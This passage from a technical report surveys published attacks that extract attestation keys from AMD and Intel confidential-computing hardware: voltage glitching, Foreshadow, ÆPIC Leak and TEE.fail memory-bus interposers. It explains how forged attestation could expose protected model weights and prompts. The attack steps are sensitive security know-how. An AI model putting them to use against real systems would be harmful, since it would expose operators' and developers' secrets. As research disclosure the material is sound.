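The equipment made about 1,100 attempts an hour. Buhren and Krachenfels report an average wait of 13.5 minutes for a success on the Zen 1 chip and 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3 chip. These figures are rough, since the success rates alone imply about 28 and 42 minutes. Successes did not come evenly over time, according to the paper, and six successes are few to base a rate on. By either estimate, an attacker with the right settings would wait less than an hour on average. Finding the settings took about half an hour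 of manual work for each chip, followed by less than six hours of automatic searching before the first success.

The researchers published signatures made with the extracted keys. Anyone can check these signatures with AMD's public certificates, so there is no real doubt that the researchers got the keys.

### Why firmware updates could not repair an extracted chip

The boot code reads the version number from a header on the main firmware, and AMD's signature normally stops anyone from changing it. Once the boot code had accepted their key, the researchers could sign firmware with any version number, and they chose 255. The number of hashes is 255 minus the version number, so the boot code skipped the hashing that normally protects newer versions and passed their firmware the values at the top of the chain. From these they computed the VCEKs of their Zen 3 chip for every possible combination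 of versions.

Now suppose AMD responds with version 5. The chip hashes its starting secret 250 times and derives a new VCEK, and AMD issues a certificate for it. The thief can do the same 250 hashes on a laptop and get the same key. Requiring version 5 doesn't help the developer, because the thief can put version 5 in a report and give it a valid signature. The same will be true of every later version, because the starting secret is in the fuses and never changes.

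Updates could not prevent new extractions either, because the glitch acts on boot code in read-only memory, before the chip has loaded any firmware that AMD could improve. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Jacob, 2021), a conference talk with the same title as the paper, lists mitigations as "none", with the hope that future processors might include some.

AMD's scheme is weak because it ties the key to a version number and not to the firmware itself. Buhren and Krachenfels suggested replacing the number with a hash of the firmware, much as Nvidia's GPUs derive their attestation keys from measurements. An attacker's firmware would then receive a secret specific to that firmware, and AMD would never have certified the resulting key. But every update would change the key, even one unrelated to security, and chips could no longer sign as an older version.

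The group's own proposal from 2019 would also have failed against the glitch, because it too used version numbers from the header. It would have slowed the attack, though, because it derived the secret for each version separately. An attacker would have needed a successful glitch for each version, whereas one is enough with AMD's hash chain.

### Reading a VM on an altered server

The attack can expose model weights in two ways, which require different kinds of access. In one, the attacker alters the server that runs the developer's VM.

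SEV has debugging commands that let the hypervisor read a VM's memory unencrypted. The firmware normally refuses these commands unless the VM's owner allowed debugging at launch. The researchers removed this check from the firmware so the hypervisor could read any VM on the machine. They demonstrated this on a Zen 2 server with the latest SEV firmware available. SEV-SNP has a similar debugging command, and Buhren and Jacob say the method works there too, but the paper demonstrates it only on Zen 2, which doesn't support SEV-SNP.

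Attestation would not reveal the attack to the developer. The measurement still matches the expected value because it doesn't cover the secure processor's firmware. The report includes the firmware's version, but the attacker chooses that number.

An attacker would have to install the microcontroller in the server, but it is small enough to fit inside the case. It could then repeat the glitch automatically at every start, and the only outward sign would be a slower boot. The attacker could also prepare one server and use the operator's management software to move the VM onto it. Buhren and Krachenfels acknowledge that data centres' locks and cameras are a real obstacle, though less so for the operator's own technicians.

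### Forging reports with a chip bought elsewhere

An attacker can carry out this attack without touching the developer's server. They can buy a chip from a shop, take as long as necessary to extract its starting secret in private, and then use the secret to sign reports for other machines.

Suppose a dishonest administrator wants the weights of a model that a developer is about to deploy. The administrator starts the developer's VM with its protection switched off, and writes a report that contains the expected measurement, the identity of the purchased chip and the latest firmware versions. The developer's verifier downloads that chip's certificate from AMD. The certificate is genuine and the signature matches, so the key server releases the decryption key into memory that the administrator can read.

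Checking the GPU as well doesn't prevent this, because the administrator can attach a genuine one and take its session keys from the unprotected VM.

A stolen endorsement key can also expose a VM that is already running on a server nobody has tampered with. Operators move VMs between servers to balance load and carry out repairs. In the original SEV, the source server's chip encrypts the VM's memory for any destination that presents a valid endorsement key, so an attacker with a stolen key can pose as the destination and decrypt the memory. The attack works only if the VM's owner has allowed migration. The operator may also require its own signature on the destination's certificate, but an administrator could probably obtain one.

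In SEV-SNP, a separate VM called a migration agent handles migration and receives the key that encrypts the migrated VM's memory. An attacker could use a forged report to persuade the migrated VM's owner to trust a malicious agent.

One purchased chip can therefore endanger machines that its buyer has no physical access to. The buyer still needs some control over where the developer's VM runs, for example through the operator's management software, so an outsider with no access to the operator's systems couldn't do much with the key. Because each processor generation has its own root key, a developer who accepts reports only from newer generations will reject one signed with a Zen 3 key.

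### AMD's response

AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement to publish. Its spokesperson stressed to The Register that the attack needs physical access to a server, Sharma reports in *AMD hardware security tricks can be bypassed with a shock of electricity*. Robert Buhren objected in TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* that a malicious administrator could buy a processor elsewhere and use its keys in the data centre without tampering with any machine there.

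AMD's point about physical access is fair for the attack that reads a VM on an altered server, but Buhren is right about forged reports. To forge a report, an attacker needs physical access to a chip, which they can get by buying one. Locks on the data centre don't prevent this attack, and a threat model that excludes physical attacks on the server doesn't exclude it, because it takes place somewhere else.

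### Extraction by software alone

Attackers no longer need physical access to a Zen 3 chip, even to extract its starting secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that obtained it from an Epyc 7413. The attack assumes full control of the host, including the ability to replace the firmware in its flash chip, which operators can do through the server's remote management controller.

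Shen and Qin began with a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. AMD encrypted its early Zen 3 firmware and signed the encrypted form. By tampering with the decryption key, Shen and Qin could make correctly signed firmware decrypt into something AMD had never written, which let them run their own code. In response to the flaw, AMD had stopped encrypting the firmware and raised its version number. Zen 3 chips still accept the old firmware, so an attacker who controls the machine can use the flaw.

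Up to this point the hash chain worked as AMD intended. Shen and Qin were running code on the secure processor, but the chip gave that code only the secret for the lowest firmware version. They couldn't compute the secrets for newer versions, and a careful developer would have refused reports from the old firmware.

Shen and Qin reached the top of the chain through a flaw in the protection of the fuses. After the boot code has read the starting secret, the hardware blocks further reading of those fuses but not writing. They could therefore burn the hash of their own public key into the fuses, after which the chip accepted firmware they had signed as version 255. They could also work out the secret one bit at a time by trying to set each bit to 1 and checking whether the VCEK changed.

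AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* adds that nobody can exploit that flaw on firmware released since the fix. Neither answer helps a developer much, because attackers choose which firmware to install on their own chips, and a secret they extract through the old firmware produces valid keys for the new firmware.

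Some operators use a different signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which belongs to the cloud provider rather than to a single chip. Shen and Qin note that the VLEK is only as safe as the VCEK, which secures the channel that delivers it to the chip. To get a VLEK, though, an attacker would presumably have to extract the secret of a chip in the provider's own fleet, since a chip bought in a shop would never receive one.

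### The attack on firmware TPMs

The secure processor also protects secrets on ordinary PCs. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys, such as the one that decrypts a laptop's disk, and releases them only if the computer started with the expected software. Many AMD machines run the TPM as firmware on the secure processor instead of using a separate chip.

Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, used the same glitch to extract a secret unique to the chip and derive the keys to everything the TPM had stored. They could then decrypt a disk protected by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, in its default mode. An attacker would need two to three hours with the computer. If the owner had also set a PIN, BitLocker's protection was only as strong as the PIN, because the TPM could no longer limit the number of guesses. A less carefully designed encryption program could leave the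 disk with no protection.

AMD rated the problem as high severity in August 2023 but announced no firmware fix. Its bulletin AMD-SB-4005, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, lists Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors for desktops and laptops. AMD says there that the attack works only on individual units and requires prolonged physical access, and that physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products. AMD thought systems with a separate security controller on the motherboard might be able to block the attack, and asked manufacturers to look into it.

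AMD's argument about individual units is reasonable for a TPM, whose stored keys unlock only the disk or accounts of its own computer. It doesn't apply to attestation, because keys extracted from a single chip can be used to sign attestation reports for other machines.

### Glitch resistance in Zen 4 and later

Chip designers could defend against glitching with circuits that monitor the supply voltage and react to sudden drops, which smartcards often contain. Buhren and Krachenfels saw promise in a design from an Nvidia patent, in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other's voltage, but warned that some drops might still go undetected. Boot code can also repeat important checks, so that one error isn't enough to pass them. Moving the voltage regulator into the processor would not stop every attack, because attackers can also cause errors with electromagnetic pulses.

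It is not publicly known which of these defences, if any, AMD has built into its newer server processors, and the available evidence is discouraging. Researchers told AMD that they had used voltage glitches to run code on the secure processor of a Ryzen 8600G, a Zen 4 desktop chip. AMD answered in August 2025 that such attacks are outside its threat model, according to the Vulners database's record of AMD's bulletin, *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025). The record lists the firmware-TPM attack as a possible consequence on this chip but doesn't mention VCEK secrets. A desktop chip is also only indirect evidence about servers, though the secure processors in both may well share much of their design.

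Shen and Qin found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 check the firmware again after decrypting it, which closes the route that worked on Zen 3. That check defends against altered firmware but was not designed to withstand errors caused by a voltage drop. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates against another physical attack on the secure processor. The updates also covered Zen 4 servers, but AMD did not describe that attack as a glitch. It is still not known whether a glitch could extract the starting secret from a Zen 4 or Zen 5 chip.

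## Extraction of Intel SGX attestation keys by software side channels

In three attacks published between 2018 and 2022, researchers also extracted attestation keys from Intel processors using only software running on the machine. Intel could fix the flaws with new microcode, whereas AMD could not repair a Zen 3 chip whose starting secret had leaked. But the updates took months to reach many machines, and Intel's attestation service sometimes kept approving vulnerable ones in the meantime.

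All three attacks targeted enclaves, the programs that SGX protects. Intel has since fixed the flaws, but the attacks still matter for confidential VMs because TDX quotes also depend on SGX.

### One enclave signs for all the others

The Quoting Enclave signs quotes for the other enclaves on a machine. In Intel's early design, each processor obtained an attestation key from Intel, and the machine stored it on disk, encrypted with a sealing key. The processor computed this sealing key from a master secret that software cannot read, and provided it to the Quoting Enclave on request. Anyone who read the sealing key while the Quoting Enclave was using it could decrypt the attestation key.

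An attacker who steals the attestation key can sign a quote for an ordinary program that imitates an enclave. The customer cannot prevent this by writing the real enclave carefully, because the real enclave never has to run.

Intel's engineers knew the Quoting Enclave was a valuable target. According to *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019), the enclave erases sensitive data as soon as possible, and nobody had found an obvious security flaw in Intel's own enclaves. These precautions did not stop the processor itself from leaking the enclave's memory.

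### Foreshadow

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) exploited speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by starting on later instructions before it has finished checking whether earlier ones are allowed. If they are not, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work still changes the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. A program can detect these changes by timing its own memory reads.

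Normally, a program that tries to read an enclave's memory gets a dummy value. The attack got around this by marking the enclave's memory as absent. The processor then reported an error, but it briefly kept working with the real data if a copy was in its level-one cache, where data is unencrypted. Timing measurements revealed that data one byte at a time.

The basic attack worked from an ordinary user's program. An attacker who controlled the operating system could also read an enclave that wasn't running. SGX lets the operating system move enclave memory out of the protected area and back, and moving a page back put its whole contents into the level-one cache, where the attacker could read them.

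The researchers used this method to extract the Quoting Enclave's sealing key, decrypt the attestation key and sign forged quotes, which Intel's attestation service accepted. They reported the attack to Intel in January 2018. Intel then found that the same flaw could let a VM read the memory of the hypervisor or other VMs.

### Two later leaks on machines Intel trusted

By 2020 Intel had revoked the keys taken with Foreshadow. *CacheOut* (Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) reports an attack called SGAxe that extracted new keys from a fully updated machine that Intel rated as trusted.

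After earlier attacks, Intel had recommended that operating systems overwrite certain small buffers inside the processor so that secrets would not remain there. The new attack waited until the operating system had overwritten them, then forced the victim's data out of the level-one cache and into one of the buffers, where the attacker could read it. It targeted an enclave's stored data by using the operating system's ability to move enclave memory. The underlying leak also exposed neural network weights belonging to other programs and other VMs. Intel's attestation service accepted quotes forged with the extracted keys.

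The attack in *ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) was simpler in one respect, because it needed neither speculative execution nor timing measurements. It exploited a flaw in the processor's interrupt controller, which handles signals that interrupt the processor's work. Software reads the controller's settings through a range of memory addresses, some of which have no defined contents. On the affected chips, reading those addresses returned leftover data that had recently passed between the second- and third-level caches.

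The attacker needed administrator rights on the physical machine. Hypervisors don't give VMs access to the controller's real addresses, so a cloud operator could mount the attack but a customer could not. Only 37.5% of each memory page leaked directly. The researchers obtained the other data they needed by interrupting the enclave and reading parts of its saved registers. In a test on an encryption library, they recovered a full key in 94 of 100 attempts, taking 1.35 seconds on average.

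Borrello and colleagues then used the leak to obtain the private attestation key of Intel's official Quoting Enclave. The decrypted file passed its built-in integrity check, which proves they had the right sealing key.

Intel's attestation service still rated vulnerable machines as trusted after the flaw became public. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues report in *SoK* that they bought an HPE server with an affected Xeon processor and extracted its attestation key while the server still had that rating.

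### Anonymous signatures

The stolen keys belonged to Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a scheme Intel designed to protect the privacy of people using SGX on their own computers. If each processor had signed with a recognisable key, services could have used its signatures to track its owner.

EPID is a group signature scheme in which each processor has its own private key, but a single public key verifies signatures from the whole group. In its most private mode, nobody, including Intel, can tell which processor made a signature or whether two signatures came from the same one.

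This anonymity also protected anyone who stole a key, because they could use it for any number of fake enclaves at once and customers could not tell that the quotes all came from the same key. To illustrate the problem, the SGAxe researchers set up a Twitter bot that signed anyone's quote with their extracted keys. Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the keys they had extracted affected millions of devices.

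Intel could revoke an individual key once it knew the key had leaked, but it was hard to identify the leaked key from a forged quote. The quote included a group number, which corresponds to a processor design and microcode version. A service could use this number to refuse a whole class of machines, although Intel did not publish which number belonged to which class.

In the later scheme, each processor has its own PCK certificate, so the relying party can see which processor a quote claims to come from. It can reject a single compromised processor while still accepting the others, and could notice if the same processor seemed to be in several data centres. Someone still has to discover that a key was stolen, and a thief who uses it sparingly may avoid attention. Operators of rented servers lose little without anonymity, since their customers usually know whose servers they are using. By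 June 2025, Intel had removed the old attestation service from its technical guidance.

### How TCB recovery works

Intel's repair procedure, called TCB recovery, replaces the attestation keys as well as patching the flaw, and it lets relying parties check whether a machine has the patch. On machines that used EPID, it worked as follows:

1. Intel wrote new microcode with a higher security version number and sent it to the makers of motherboards and servers.
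2. The makers built the microcode into updates for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.
3. The machine's owner installed the update and restarted. The processor could then derive keys for the new version, and the machine obtained a new attestation key.
4. Intel's attestation service began to report machines without the update as "out of date". Relying parties could then refuse them.

As with AMD's VCEK scheme, a processor running old microcode cannot derive the keys for later versions. In all three attacks, the researchers read derived keys but never obtained the master secret used to derive them. An update could therefore give the machine new keys that an attacker could not compute.

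The BIOS update was the slowest part. Operating systems can also load new microcode, and Microsoft released Windows updates for three of six SGX flaws within a week. But the processor derived its keys before Windows started, so a machine patched this way still counted as out of date. Intel later let the operating system raise the version number on machines that use per-processor certificates.

Van Schaik and colleagues collected BIOS updates from six manufacturers and searched them for the microcode that fixed six SGX flaws, to measure how long the manufacturers took to release the fixes. The manufacturers' median delays after a flaw became public ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the median of the six figures was 52 days. The true delays were probably longer, because the calculation left out products that never got a fix. It also covered only the time until an update became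 available, and many owners may never have installed it.

Even an updated machine may not get a simple "up to date" result. For ÆPIC Leak, Intel returns a status indicating that the enclave's software also needs hardening, and adds a warning if hyper-threading (running two tasks on one processor core) is on. Intel acknowledges that its data cannot show whether the enclave has the software fix, so the relying party has to find out for itself.

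### How long vulnerable machines kept passing

ÆPIC Leak was reported to Intel in December 2021 and became public on August 9, 2022. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website for van Schaik and Seto's research, Intel's service still rated affected machines as trusted two months later, although working attack code was freely available. The site also lists March 7, 2023, seven months after the flaw became public, as Intel's original date for completing the recovery. After the researchers contacted Intel, it moved the date to November 29, 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

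Intel explains that it used these grace periods to avoid cutting off many users before they could update. Under EPID, a service often did not know who its users were and could not update their machines. Some software companies wanted a longer grace period and others wanted none, but all services relied on Intel's one attestation service, so Intel had to choose one default for everybody.

That reasoning makes sense for a company with millions of home users, but not for anyone protecting a valuable secret. The Secret Network, a blockchain that promised private transactions, gave the same master key to an enclave on every participating machine. Van Schaik and Seto's group joined the network with a vulnerable machine that passed attestation and used ÆPIC Leak to extract the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction made since the network introduced them in 2020.

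The network's developers stopped new machines from joining on October 4, 2022 and later switched to a new master key. They could not protect the old transactions, because someone who had joined before the freeze could have kept the encrypted copy of the old key and extracted the key months later. The developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. An AI developer who had released weights to a vulnerable server would likewise be unable to protect those weights afterward.

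A relying party can also undo the benefit of TCB recovery by accepting unpatched machines. PowerDVD, a program for playing high-definition discs, did this because many home users would struggle to update their BIOS. Intel had fixed Foreshadow years earlier, but researchers ran PowerDVD on an unpatched processor from the first SGX generation, extracted the processor's attestation key with Foreshadow, and used that key to obtain the keys that protect the discs.

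### Grace periods after EPID

With per-processor certificates, relying parties can check quotes themselves and choose their own grace periods. They use TCB info, a signed file from Intel that lists which versions are current. They can get an updated file as early as the day a flaw becomes public, or accept Intel's default, which arrives later.

The default became much slower after 2023. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that valid versions of the file used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel kept an outdated version valid for up to six months after the recovery of March 12, 2024, and extended the period to 12 months for the recovery of November 12, 2024. Intel confirms the 12-month policy and says the changes give customers more choice.

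The old and new files both carried valid Intel signatures, and a verifier could not tell from the signatures alone which was newer. An operator could put off updates for a year and supply the old file to the developer, whose checks would still pass. Beekman's account is plausible given Intel's own policy, although he works for Fortanix, which sells attestation products and has an interest in publicising the problem. Fortanix raised the issue in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing numbers that identify the newest version. Developers are protected only if their verifier checks these numbers and rejects old files.

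### What updates can and cannot repair

The recoveries are good evidence for relying on a vendor. Intel corrected flaws in chips it had already sold, across whole product lines, without replacing the hardware. It could also let remote customers check that a machine had the correction. Individual operators could not have done this, because only Intel can sign new microcode and certify new keys.

The original Foreshadow paper, in a passage quoted by the security company Anjuna, stressed that the attack exploited a mistake in the processor and not a fault in SGX's architecture. In their 2019 paper, Van Bulck and colleagues still called the SGX design brittle, because a leak of secret data from one enclave was enough to undermine attestation everywhere. Both judgments seem right, since Intel could fix each leak, but another could have the same effect as long as one enclave signs for the others.

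New leaks kept appearing, including in newer processors. The table shows which of the three flaws affected each of several Intel processor families, according to van Schaik and colleagues.

| Processor family | Foreshadow | SGAxe | ÆPIC Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake, Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coffee Lake Refresh and Whiskey Lake | No | Yes | No |
| Comet Lake | No | No | No |
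| Ice Lake and Rocket Lake | No | No | Yes |

Comet Lake escaped all three, but other attacks on SGX affected it.

Repairs also stop when Intel stops supporting a chip. General updates end first, and Intel may then offer further updates for a fee. Once all servicing has ended, Intel no longer looks for flaws in the chip, and from the next TCB recovery the chip cannot get a positive attestation result under Intel's newest TCB info. This protects relying parties that use the newest TCB info, but it can force an operator to replace working servers.

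Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, reports that in March 2026 a researcher named Ermolov ran unauthorised microcode on Intel's Gemini Lake processor and extracted one of its SGX root keys, the Global Wrapping Key. Because that key is in the processor's fuses, Intel cannot replace it through TCB recovery.

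## Extraction of Intel attestation keys from the memory bus

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the memory bus, the wiring that carries data between a processor and its memory modules. They used two of them to extract attestation keys from Intel servers, including one that Intel rated as fully up to date. The earlier attacks Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak exploited mistakes that Intel could correct with new microcode. The 2025 attacks exploited the way Intel chose to encrypt memory in its server chips, which microcode cannot change.

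### Why server chips repeat their ciphertexts

The first version of SGX kept counters for the protected memory and used them in the encryption, so writing the same value twice produced different ciphertexts. The tree of check values that Intel later dropped stopped attackers from resetting these counters to earlier values.

The tree also limited how much memory SGX could protect. Johnson and colleagues explain that each extra level multiplied the protected memory by eight but gave the processor more of the tree to fetch. According to Intel, its Xeon server processors before the third generation could protect at most 256 MB for SGX, while some current ones protect 512 GB each, or 1 TB in a server with two processors. Going from 256 MB to 1 TB is a 4,096-fold increase, which would have required four more levels in the old design.

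Intel switched to AES-XTS, a standard method also common in disk encryption. It computes the ciphertext from the data, the key and the memory address, without a counter. The encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Only a change of address makes the same data encrypt differently under the same key. The processor splits each 64-byte line of memory into four 16-byte blocks, and Intel notes that an attacker can build a separate dictionary for each block.

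Johnson and colleagues acknowledged this drawback in 2021. Intel is less careful in the support article that gives the 1 TB figure, which calls the memory "integrity-protected" and the guarantees strong. This description is accurate for software attacks, but not for physical attacks in the ordinary mode.

Intel's stronger mode would not have prevented the key extractions. Its check values let the processor detect altered data, but they cannot reveal an attacker who only reads the bus, and the ciphertexts still repeat.

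### How repeats give away a secret

Intel's attestation keys use ECDSA, a common signature scheme. To sign a message, a program picks a new secret number *k* and multiplies a fixed public value, *G*, by it. Suppose that, to save time, the program first stores 0, 1, 2 and 3 times *G* in a small table. It then goes through *k* one base-4 digit at a time, copying the matching table entry to a working slot in memory and adding it to a running total. A well-written program reads the whole table at every step, so that nobody can learn anything about *k* from the addresses it reads.

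Let *k* be 2,230, which is 202312 in base 4. An attacker who watches the working slot sees one ciphertext at each step, shortened here to four characters:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret digit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ciphertext on the bus | e08b | 9c41 | e08b | 1fd6 | 52e7 | e08b |

The attacker can't decrypt these ciphertexts, but can see from the repeats that steps 1, 3 and 6 used the same digit and that the other three steps each used a different one. There are only 24 ways to match four ciphertexts to four digits, so *k* has 24 possible values instead of 4,096. The attacker can test each one against the finished signature, which is public. A real *k* of about 256 bits would take 128 steps but still leave only 24 candidates.

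An attacker who knows the *k* used in a single signature can compute the private key. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*, where *s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k*. Here *h* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Rearranging gives *d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r*, where everything on the right except *k* is public.

Real programs often use larger tables. A table with 16 entries allows about 21 trillion ways to match ciphertexts to digits, which makes trial and error impractical. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a better method in their conference poster *TEE.fail*. They recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries to make a dictionary, then looked up the ciphertext of each entry the program selected.

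Programmers can disrupt such attacks by mixing random values into sensitive data. Intel warns that doing this once only makes the dictionary larger. For real protection, the program has to change the random values at every write, which takes extra memory. Developers could do this for a few keys in their own code, but they would have to find every place where a secret passes through memory, including inside libraries.

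### WireTap and Battering RAM

Lee, Jung and colleagues had already spied on the memory bus in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), recording which addresses an enclave used. Neither Intel's chips nor the other enclave designs they considered encrypted addresses. Their attack could reveal a secret only if the addresses the victim used depended on it. Chuang and colleagues cite this work for an equipment cost of about $170,000 and say that operators of services built on TEEs often dismissed physical attacks as needing a controlled laboratory and expensive instruments.

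Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University undermined that argument with WireTap, an attack they disclosed on September 30, 2025. They placed an interposer on DDR4 memory, the type that Intel's third-generation Xeon servers use. SecurityWeek reported that anyone could build the device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The researchers slowed the memory traffic enough to record it. They also flushed the processor's cache, because data that stays in the cache never crosses the bus.

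The attack extracted a signing key for SGX quotes. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the extraction took under 45 minutes, and quotes forged with the key passed Intel's verification library. The researchers used one forged quote to join a test version of the Secret Network and received its consensus seed, the shared secret on which the network's privacy depends. Three years earlier, Van Schaik and Seto's group had obtained the real network's master key through ÆPIC Leak. The network was now vulnerable to a second method, which no microcode update could stop.

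Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven, also used an interposer on DDR4 memory, but this one interfered with the traffic instead of only recording it. KU Leuven said the hardware cost less than 50 euros. The interposer changes the address lines so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which is called aliasing.

Johnson and colleagues had worried about aliases when they designed SGX for servers. Intel's server chips mark protected memory, which stops ordinary software from reading it through an alias. The marks can't reveal an alias between two enclaves, because both enclaves write marked lines. Johnson and colleagues found no hardware they could add to detect such an alias on a running machine, so they had trusted firmware check for aliases once, at start-up.

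KU Leuven's interposer passes the start-up check by behaving normally. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that "with just a flip of a switch" it then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. This is especially dangerous for SGX, which encrypts every enclave with the same key. An attacker who aliases their own enclave to another enclave's memory can therefore have the processor decrypt the other enclave's data.

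AMD's SEV-SNP gives each VM a separate key, so the same technique would not decrypt another VM's data. An attacker can still corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, both of which SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Intel and AMD both added start-up checks after the same team's BadRAM attack in 2024, but Battering RAM bypassed them on both companies' chips.

Intel described WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. For the first four weeks after WireTap, the attacks were more of a warning than a direct threat to AI developers using Intel's confidential VMs, because those VMs mostly run on newer servers with DDR5.

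### TEE.fail

On October 28, 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which extended WireTap to DDR5. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. These include the processors a developer would normally rent for TDX.

The equipment again cost less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues bought parts on second-hand marketplaces and assembled the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They recorded the traffic with old logic analysers, which capture digital signals but were never intended for DDR5. The poster calls the earlier estimate of $170,000 "vastly overestimated".

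With cheap instruments, the researchers could monitor only one memory channel. Intel's servers need at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, which with DDR5 means at least 16 channels. The researchers therefore worked out how the processor spreads addresses over the modules, then modified the host's operating system so that the data they wanted went through the channel they were monitoring.

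The researchers also had to get the data onto the bus at the right time. As with WireTap, they flushed the cache to force the processor to use the memory modules. They controlled the protected program's progress closely enough to match its steps with the recording. A malicious operator could do the same, because under SGX and TDX the host controls where programs are placed in memory and when they run.

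The researchers attacked Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, on which both SGX and TDX depend. They recovered the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) by recording the enclave's memory traffic during a single signing operation. With the PCK, they could certify their own attestation key, which had never been inside Intel's Quoting Enclave, and use it to sign any SGX or TDX quote on any computer, even one without a TEE.

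The machine and the forged quotes both had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel gives. Chuang and colleagues believe this was the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a TDX system with that status. In the SGX attacks of 2018 to 2022, a cautious relying party could refuse unpatched machines once Intel had released a fix. In this attack, a relying party with the strictest policy on microcode versions would still have accepted the forged quotes.

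Intel's usual repair, TCB recovery, would not help much. It gives each updated processor a new PCK, but an attacker who still has the server could extract the new key with the same interposer. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, and the researchers expect such attacks to keep working for the foreseeable future. Intel can revoke a PCK's certificate once it learns that the key was stolen.

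Shen and Qin, who extracted AMD's secrets using software, write that attacks on memory generally demand less of the attacker than fault injection, which includes voltage glitching. This is doubtful on equipment cost alone, since the Berlin group's main parts for glitching cost about $42. But a glitch succeeds only once in hundreds of attempts, while TEE.fail needs just one recorded signature.

Intel could perhaps harden its own enclaves against the attack by adding randomness to their calculations, but this would not protect other enclaves. On the Secret Network, the researchers left Intel's enclaves alone and used the interposer to read a private key from the network's own enclave, which gave them the network's master key. Any program that handles a long-lived key in deterministically encrypted memory may be open to the same attack.

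The researchers also attacked BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system that handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month inside TDX VMs. With forged attestation, a malicious operator could obtain BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users undetected.

### An OpenSSL key from an AMD server

AMD's memory encryption is deterministic too. Earlier attacks exploited this without an interposer, because the hypervisor could read a confidential VM's ciphertext and look for repeats. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 server processors, blocks such reads by software, but the ciphertext still travels over the bus to the memory modules.

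Chuang and colleagues put their interposer on a Zen 5 server with Ciphertext Hiding enabled. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. OpenSSL's ECDSA code is constant-time, meaning that its running time and the addresses it reads don't depend on the key. Constant-time code defeats attacks that rely on timing or addresses, such as Lee and Jung's, but it doesn't stop equal values from producing equal ciphertexts.

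These keys belonged to the software in the VM, not to AMD. The researchers broke VM isolation only on the server they were tapping. They did not report extracting a VCEK, so they could not forge reports for other AMD machines. In this respect the attack did less damage on AMD than on Intel.

This may be bad enough for the developer whose VM is on that server, because a VM that serves a model usually holds a private key that identifies it to the key server and to users. Someone who extracted that key might be able to impersonate the VM and request the key that decrypts the weights. The weights themselves are probably harder to extract this way, because a 16-byte block of weights can take an enormous number of values and a program that only runs the model does not keep rewriting them.

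### A GPU report from another computer

Once they had a PCK, the researchers turned to AI services that also use confidential GPUs. These services show users a quote from the processor and a report from the GPU. The researchers could use the PCK to forge the quote. They had no Nvidia key to forge the report, but their attack did not require one.

An Nvidia attestation report identifies the GPU's firmware and driver, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes. It does not identify the confidential VM using the GPU, so the report is equally valid whichever machine presents it. The verifier's nonce shows that the report is new, but an attacker can forward the nonce to a GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's report.

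Chuang and colleagues tried this on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running packaged applications in TDX VMs. They presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own. They then attacked two applications built on dstack, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks (documents containing runnable code) and one that gives users access to a large language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran without TEE protection.

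A genuine Nvidia GPU signed the report, but that GPU was not running the workload. The researchers did not break any Nvidia key or defeat the isolation inside Nvidia's GPU.

Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter*, written for users of a service that offers many companies' models, promises that not even the hypervisor or the host's operating system can read the GPU's memory. That may well be true of an H100 in confidential mode. But users of the researchers' unprotected copy of the language-model application would have received the same attestation evidence as users of a protected one, and the operator could have read every prompt.

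An attacker with a stolen PCK could forge a quote, pair it with a borrowed GPU report and obtain model weights, just as an attacker with a forged AMD report can. The researchers did not steal any weights in their demonstration, but a key server that relied on the same two pieces of evidence would have been no better able to detect the fraud.

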